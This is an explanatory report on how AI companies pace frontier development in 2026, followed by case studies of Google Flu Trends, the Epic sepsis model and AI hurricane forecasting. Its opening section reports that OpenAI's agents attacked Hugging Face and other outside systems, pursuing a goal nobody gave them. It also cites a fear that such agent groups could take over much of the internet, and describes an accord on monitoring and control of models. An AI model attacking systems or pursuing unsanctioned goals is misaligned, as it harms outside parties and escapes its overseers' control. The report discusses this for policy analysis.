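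OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause model training. He later said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". A safety policy is supposed to make a company stop before a failure like the Hugging Face attack.

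Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

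Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company (which Anthropic immediately promised), limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

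Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. But saying that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times also reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems.

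### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic made its most concrete move on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted stronger security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and would wait longer if necessary.

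The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model of racing labs, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even so, most of the 42-day delay does not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

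Anthropic can recover much of the time lost by delaying one training run because its other research continued. Its staff can spend those weeks improving training methods and smaller models, then use what they have learned when the run begins.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each rule would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the takeoff period.

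| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than delaying a single run because it applies to each new model and interrupts the use of each model to help build the next. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

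The delay's value also depends on more than when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public could be safer even if the model arrives only two days later. But the six weeks would achieve little if the security work was going to happen anyway. To judge the delay, outsiders will need evidence of what improved during it.

The commercial cost is hard to measure too. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think the news as a whole was bad for the company, but one morning's share price doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Investors may also have expected the proposed laws to restrain Anthropic's competitors.

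### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could keep a slowdown from helping their rivals by all slowing down together. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers may get less and pay more. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

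Less than a week after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, and executives can favour the same policy without conspiring. But the risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing the limits on development speed that would make a joint slowdown work.

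Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Both could be right, since a company can improve its own testing without its rivals' consent but can't arrange for them to slow down.

President Trump was also unwilling to provide the support that a joint slowdown needed. His administration opposed Amodei's call, and Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

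- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

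A company could satisfy all four requirements while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. An audit may slow a careless company if its board refuses to proceed until staff fix a problem, but the accord is voluntary and sets no common limit on how fast companies train models. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Amodei described it as only "a start".

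The administration has since added deadlines. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. How useful the audits are will depend on those standards and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

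China makes a purely American agreement less attractive. Amodei wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts that the lead is short, but he thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead.

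Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build safe AI. If a year is enough, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. If it takes ten years, slowing down would only give China time to overtake them, unless China slowed down too.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Anthropic has cited treaties on nuclear missiles as a rough model for a global slowdown. It said the leading labs would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Evaluators inside companies could help detect cheating. The difficulty of detecting it also undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

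### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics of the July statement accused its signatories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. They also asked why the industry wanted the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. In his newsletter, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November. Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and supervisors inside banks, because the government can impose serious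 penalties on a bank that ignores its supervisors.

A slowdown could protect today's leading companies. Large companies can afford expensive compulsory audits more easily than new ones can. If the rules also froze companies' relative positions, the leader could profit for longer before anyone caught up.

However, a 60-day wait that applies only to models significantly more capable than existing ones falls most heavily on the companies at the frontier, and followers can use the time to catch up. Some of Amodei's other proposals would also restrict his own company. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones used only inside a company. He opposes using federal law to block stricter state laws in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. Mowshowitz, who is often critical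 of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). An incumbent looking only for protection would more likely ask for one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

Amodei may still have self-interested motives, but a good rule can have self-interested supporters. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, even selfish firms have a reason to want one. It is more useful to ask who would write and enforce the rules, and whether a new company could afford to follow them. Karpf's objection to evaluators without penalties is therefore stronger than his point about Anthropic's lead, because it would apply no matter who had proposed the evaluators.

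The usual explanation for why the companies don't just stop is that a company stopping alone would lose its place to rivals and might not make anyone safer. Anthropic's six-week delay weakens that explanation a little, since it shows that a leading company could wait that long, but it doesn't show that the company could wait a year.

### What a company will do alone

Anthropic has kept the commitments it could meet regardless of what its rivals did. It says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and it kept them when it rewrote its policy. It dropped its open-ended promise to pause because it expected to be unable to implement the later safeguards, even though the promise had not yet become difficult to keep.

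The waiting period gives a rough measure of how much rivals affect a company's safety commitments. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be reasonable if the law required it of everyone, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since a company trying out a new rule might start with a short wait anyway. But models of racing firms predict such a gap, and it exists even though Anthropic says it wants to go slower.

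A voluntary delay can still be useful because it can show that a practice is workable, as Anthropic's first policy did. Competition for recruits may then help spread the practice. Amodei admits that a leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the company therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards more powerful AI.

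A company that sets its own delay can also end it. Anthropic could extend its six weeks, but it could also abandon the 14-day wait if a competitor pulled ahead, just as it abandoned the pause. Joint commitments could remove much of that temptation, but so far the companies have jointly agreed only to audits, which don't require any of them to give up a competitive position.

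## Two commercial predictors in public health: Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model

Outsiders rarely learn how much safety work an AI company skipped before a release, but they can compare a forecast with what happened. Two commercial predictors in public health did much worse in use than their makers' early figures suggested. Google Flu Trends estimated how many people were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

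### How Google turned searches into flu estimates

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu partly through the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. These figures take a week or two to appear. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, developed Flu Trends to estimate the same share sooner from Google searches, and launched it in 2008.

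Google began with 50 million common search queries, according to *Social media*, a paper on tracking outbreaks. For each query, it fitted an equation of this form to past data:

log(I / (1 − I)) = a + b × log(Q / (1 − Q))

Here, I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the query, and a and b are the constants that best fit the data. If b is 1 and both shares are small, doubling Q roughly doubles the estimate of I. Google checked how closely each query matched the CDC's record and combined the 45 best into one model.

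Google fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the winter of 2007–08. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* gives an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Google was right to test the model on new data, but one ordinary winter couldn't show how accurate it would be in an unusual one.

The method also risked selecting queries that matched the flu record by chance, because Google was choosing among 50 million queries to match only 1,152 data points. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) considered this a warning sign in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in Science. If one unrelated query in a million matched by chance, there would be 50 of them, more than the whole model used. Google's engineers found some, such as searches about high school basketball, which people play in winter, and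 removed them by hand, but they couldn't be sure of recognising every coincidence.

### A missed wave and two years of overestimates

Flu Trends missed the first wave of H1N1, a new strain of flu that began to spread in the United States in spring 2009. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it failed when flu arrived out of season. The link between searches and illness from past winters no longer held, a problem known as distribution shift.

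Google updated the model in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the new version did better on the second wave. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) assessed both versions in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Publication opened the study to scrutiny, but it was not an external validation, because three of the four authors worked at Google and the fourth at the CDC.

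The updated model then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season. At one point in the following season, it estimated more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. It also put that season's peak three weeks late. A clinic that used these estimates to plan staffing could have had too many staff on duty after the real peak.

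News coverage is the usual explanation for the overestimates. Frightening reports about flu may lead healthy people to search for symptoms, and the model has no way to separate their searches from those of people who are ill. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in 2012–13, but they doubt that it explains errors lasting more than two years, especially since the model had performed adequately during earlier flu scares.

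### How improvements to search spoiled the data

Lazer and colleagues think the more likely cause was that Google kept changing its search service. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who searched for "fever" might now see flu among the results and then search for flu treatments, whether or not they had flu.

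If 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and the new suggestions raise the share of searches that are about flu by half without any more people falling ill, the equation above with b equal to 1 would give an estimate of about 3%. The model assumes that people's searches change only because their health or the season has changed, but Google was also changing them.

Google made these changes to serve its users and its business, including advertising. It reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012. A change that made search more useful could make the flu estimates worse, which was an externality for the people who relied on them. Google would have had to recheck the flu model after every search change to prevent this, which would have taken engineers' time and earned nothing.

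The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. Google could have tested the explanation directly by rerunning the model without the changes to search. Lazer and colleagues couldn't, because Google never published the 45 queries and the few examples it released seemed misleading.

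### What old official data could do

Flu usually changes gradually, so the CDC's figures from a few weeks ago are a good estimate of current levels. Lazer and colleagues built a simple model from these delayed figures and the usual seasonal pattern, and its average error was 36% smaller than that of Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data alone gave a better estimate of current flu than Flu Trends did.

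A third model, which combined Flu Trends with the delayed CDC data and corrected for recent errors, did best. Its average error was 52% smaller than that of Flu Trends alone and 25% smaller than that of the simple model. Searches therefore contained useful information about flu. An overestimate by Google one week usually meant another the next, so regular recalibration could have removed much of the error.

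The comparison matters because some people treated Flu Trends as a replacement for official data. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes similar systems as being used in place of reports from clinics. A correlation of 0.97 looks less impressive if copying last month's figures would have done nearly as well. Lazer and colleagues suggest that search data would have been more valuable for estimating flu in small areas, where the CDC has little data.

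Google recalibrated the model again for the 2013–14 season, but a follow-up by the same critics found that it "still appears sick". Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015. The overestimates had damaged the service's reputation, and the free estimates brought in no revenue to pay for upkeep.

### A sepsis warning inside the hospital record

Hospitals pay for the Epic sepsis model as part of a much larger product, the electronic health record system sold by Epic Systems. Epic had 41.3% of the US hospital inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released the first version of the sepsis model in 2018. The model uses information in a patient's record to calculate a risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

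Earlier treatment of sepsis can save lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it is developing. In June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation, in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

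The Michigan researchers evaluated the model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare.

At the threshold the hospital used, these were the results for every 1,000 stays:

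- About 66 patients had sepsis.
- The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
- It missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.

The model therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 22 patients it caught. Only about 5 in every 1,000 stays involved a patient with sepsis whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

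At Michigan's threshold, the model was correct about 80% of the time. Tech Brew (2021) reported 63%, but that figure was the model's AUC, which doesn't measure how often a model is correct. A model that never flagged anyone would have been correct 93% of the time, since most patients don't have sepsis, but it would have missed every case.

### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but doctors sometimes miss it.

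The model's score could also reflect what doctors already suspected. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5. A researcher who compares only the last two times will count the score as a warning nearly three hours early, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

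A later study of about 77,000 adults tested for this problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model's first version scored 87% when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before the order for a blood culture, a test for infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before treatment or testing to a coin toss.

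The model's performance also varied between hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine that Patel and colleagues studied. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Using a model at another hospital can therefore cause distribution shift, even if nothing changes over time.

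The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model recognises it equally well everywhere. If the model caught 33% of cases and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients, as it did in Michigan, but only 3% of patients had sepsis, about 6% of alerts would be correct instead of 12%. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

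### How hospitals came to use an unproven model

Hospitals had some information about the model before 2021. Epic said customers could see its formula, inputs and accuracy figures. But outsiders couldn't see this information, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that nobody had published an independent validation. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

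The model was also easy to adopt because it came with a record system the hospitals already used. Hospitals wanted to improve their sepsis care partly because federal agencies judged them on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic offered some hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms. Such incentives reward hospitals for adopting a model whether or not it works.

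Each hospital could have tested the model on its own patients, but that takes data scientists and time. Some hospitals told STAT that patients benefited after the hospitals had spent at least a year refining the model. A hospital that tests the model and publishes its results helps every other customer but does all the work itself, so few have much reason to do so. Failures were also hard to notice, because a patient whose sepsis the model missed might have become just as ill without the model, and no rule required hospitals to report such cases centrally.

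### Epic's reply and its revised model

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said their threshold was low, and more suitable for a team that wants to assess many patients than for ordinary ward staff. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also can't fix the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Epic's argument about tuning is a better defence, but it also means that a hospital couldn't rely on Epic's headline figures before tuning the model.

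Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Experts published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released its first model, but Epic said the definition didn't exist when it developed that model.

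Three independent evaluations from 2026 cover the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Wong had also led the Michigan study, which criticised the first version, so he was not an obvious ally of Epic. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied the new version at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Tufts Medicine without local training. The table gives results for whole hospital encounters, beside those of the 2021 study.

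| Where researchers tested it | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 study | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | New, locally trained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | New, locally trained | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | New, not locally trained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

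The second and third rows are the best evidence of improvement, since they compare both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. This time, Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 was within the range that Wong and colleagues found. The new version also relies less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before a doctor ordered antibiotics or certain tests, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

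Most of the new version's alerts are still false alarms. At the University of Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it would flag about 188 patients in every 1,000 encounters, including about 25 of the 41 with sepsis. The first version flagged a similar number, 181, in the 2021 study, although the two studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently.

The 60% figure also excludes some of the earliest cases. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the model in a patient's first hour unless they have a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all cases.

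Tuttle and colleagues argue that judging the model once per hospital stay overstates how well it works for staff, who see its alerts one at a time. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. The locally trained model at Mass General Brigham did much better on individual predictions, with an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours, so the lack of local training may partly explain the result at Tufts.

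A score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the model relatively poorly calibrated, and even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of its alerts were correct.

None of the three evaluations shows whether the new version saves lives. In one hospital study of the first version, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after staff began receiving alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

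### Did a race cause these failures?

No published evidence shows that Google rushed to beat another flu tracker. Flu Trends came from its philanthropic arm, and Google had years to correct the model. Competition may have influenced Google's changes to its search engine, since it wanted to keep its users and advertisers, but a search monopoly would also have reasons to improve its service. Poor maintenance explains the long run of errors better than competition does, and Google's secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find the cause.

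Nobody has published evidence that Epic cut testing short to release a sepsis model before its competitors, though it may have wanted to be first. Hospitals rarely change record systems, so a competitor with a better sepsis model couldn't easily take Epic's customers. Pressure to release first would also mainly explain a rushed launch, but the model's figures stayed weak for years afterward.

Weak buyers and secrecy fit the facts better, since hospitals had little to judge the model by except Epic's own figures. More competition might have helped if hospitals could have compared products on the same patients. Wong and colleagues note that several other sepsis models have reportedly performed better overall than Epic's new version. In May 2026, about eight years after Epic's model came into use, a rival company, Bayesian Health, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared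 its continuous AI sepsis monitor. Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* describes this as the first clearance of its kind.

The new sepsis model also shows that Epic hadn't faced a strict trade-off between safety and performance. The first version was far enough below the best achievable performance that Epic could reduce both missed cases and false alarms. But hospitals have to do the work of switching, and 95 organisations used the new version in August 2025, fewer than used the old one.

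Results for Epic's other tools suggest that its performance figures aren't always too high. Patel and colleagues pooled studies of five Epic models and found that three, including the first sepsis model, performed below the ranges Epic had reported. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration had an AUC of 0.79, almost exactly Epic's own figure. A buyer couldn't have known in advance which of Epic's figures to trust, which is the best argument for external validation.

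### Rules for prediction tools in health care

A 2023 rule from the US federal health technology office, ONC, requires developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. Healthcare Dive reports that this information includes how a tool should be used, its known risks, and how the developer maintains and updates it. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

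In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a plan to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The plan was still a proposal in August 2026. If ONC adopts it, the requirements will end when the final rule takes effect (ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*).

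Disclosure to customers alone would probably not have prevented the problems with the first sepsis model, since Epic's customers could already see its accuracy figures. But a repeal would leave hospitals without data scientists more dependent on what vendors choose to tell them. A requirement to publish the results of tests at independent hospitals would address the problem more directly and save each hospital from discovering the same weakness for itself.

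The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, state the system's accuracy, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after they sell it. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Monitoring is the duty most relevant to Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model, because their weaknesses became clear only in use.

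These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the covered products can include medical devices such as a sepsis predictor.

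A service like Google Flu Trends would probably not count as high-risk, because it estimates illness across a population and does not make decisions about individuals. A health agency that relied on it, as weather agencies may rely on private forecasting models, would need a contract that gave it any right to inspect or test the service. Google provided Flu Trends for free, so agencies had little leverage to negotiate for that right.

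## AI weather forecasts and the public services that use them

Weather agencies have begun to use forecasts from private AI models, much as some people used Google Flu Trends in place of official data. The weather models have a far better record to date, and anyone can check their forecasts against the actual weather within days. It is less clear how well they predict weather more extreme than any in their training data, or what happens to a public service that comes to depend on a product it doesn't control.

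### How a model learns the weather

A traditional weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the laws of physics to calculate the next state, then the one after that. This requires a supercomputer to work through millions of equations, as Dineen explains in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (2026).

Developers train a learned model on decades of past weather instead of programming it with explicit physical equations. They repeatedly give it the weather at one moment, have it predict the weather some hours later, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. The trained model can then forecast tomorrow's weather from today's conditions.

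AI weather models are trained mostly on a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather. This is usually ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. ECMWF combined old observations with a physics-based model, which filled the gaps between them. So even an AI model with no equations of physics built in learns from data produced partly by a physics-based model.

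Once trained, an AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). Speed matters to the US National Hurricane Center because it publishes each forecast three hours after the forecast's start time. The main American physics-based model, GFS, needs about four hours, so forecasters have to adjust its previous run instead. A faster model could make this adjustment unnecessary, although some AI models were not reliably available on time in 2025, according to the centre's *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026).

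### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind introduced its hurricane model in June 2025. Its engineers trained it on past global weather and 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that they worked closely with scientists at the Hurricane Center and Colorado State University.

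After each season, the Hurricane Center compares every forecast with its own reconstruction of what each storm did. The table gives average errors in the forecast position of Atlantic storms in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). HCCA is a blend of several models that corrects for their past errors.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | GFS | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
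| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 | 59 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than that of the official forecast and about half that of GFS. At four days its error was only slightly smaller than the official forecast's, and at five days it was slightly larger. The five-day result comes from 59 forecasts of a few storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did best at long range, with a five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast.

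DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were less impressive. In the Atlantic, its average error in wind speed three days ahead was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 knots for the official forecast.

Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before writing the official forecast, so comparing the two is not a fair test. The 2025 season was the first in which the Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily work. If the model improved the official forecast, the table understates the model's value. Smaller position errors do not mean that the model could replace the forecasters, who also predict how far a storm's winds extend and decide where to issue warnings. Cangialosi, one of the forecasters, told CNN (2025) that AI "makes mistakes" and that no model can get a storm's track, intensity and effects exactly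 right.

By early September 2026, DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA's were the most accurate (WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). No hurricane had yet formed in the Atlantic that year, so the Atlantic figures came from weaker storms.

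### Hurricane Isaias

The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Panhandle from the start.

In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) reports preliminary results from HurriLab, a weather technology company that compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's ensembles predicted the time of the hurricane's landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the location. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. People who used those forecasts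 to time their evacuation could still have been at home when the hurricane arrived.

ECMWF and the US weather service also run AI ensembles. In HurriLab's comparison of track forecasts, these came second to DeepMind's and well ahead of the physics-based ensembles. The advantage therefore came partly from AI models in general, not only from DeepMind's.

Isaias was only one storm, and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the Hurricane Center, so he may have been inclined to favor them. But DeepMind also did well on a much stronger storm, Melissa, a Category 5 hurricane that hit Jamaica in October 2025. According to NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, DeepMind was the best individual model for Melissa's track and matched or slightly beat the official forecast.

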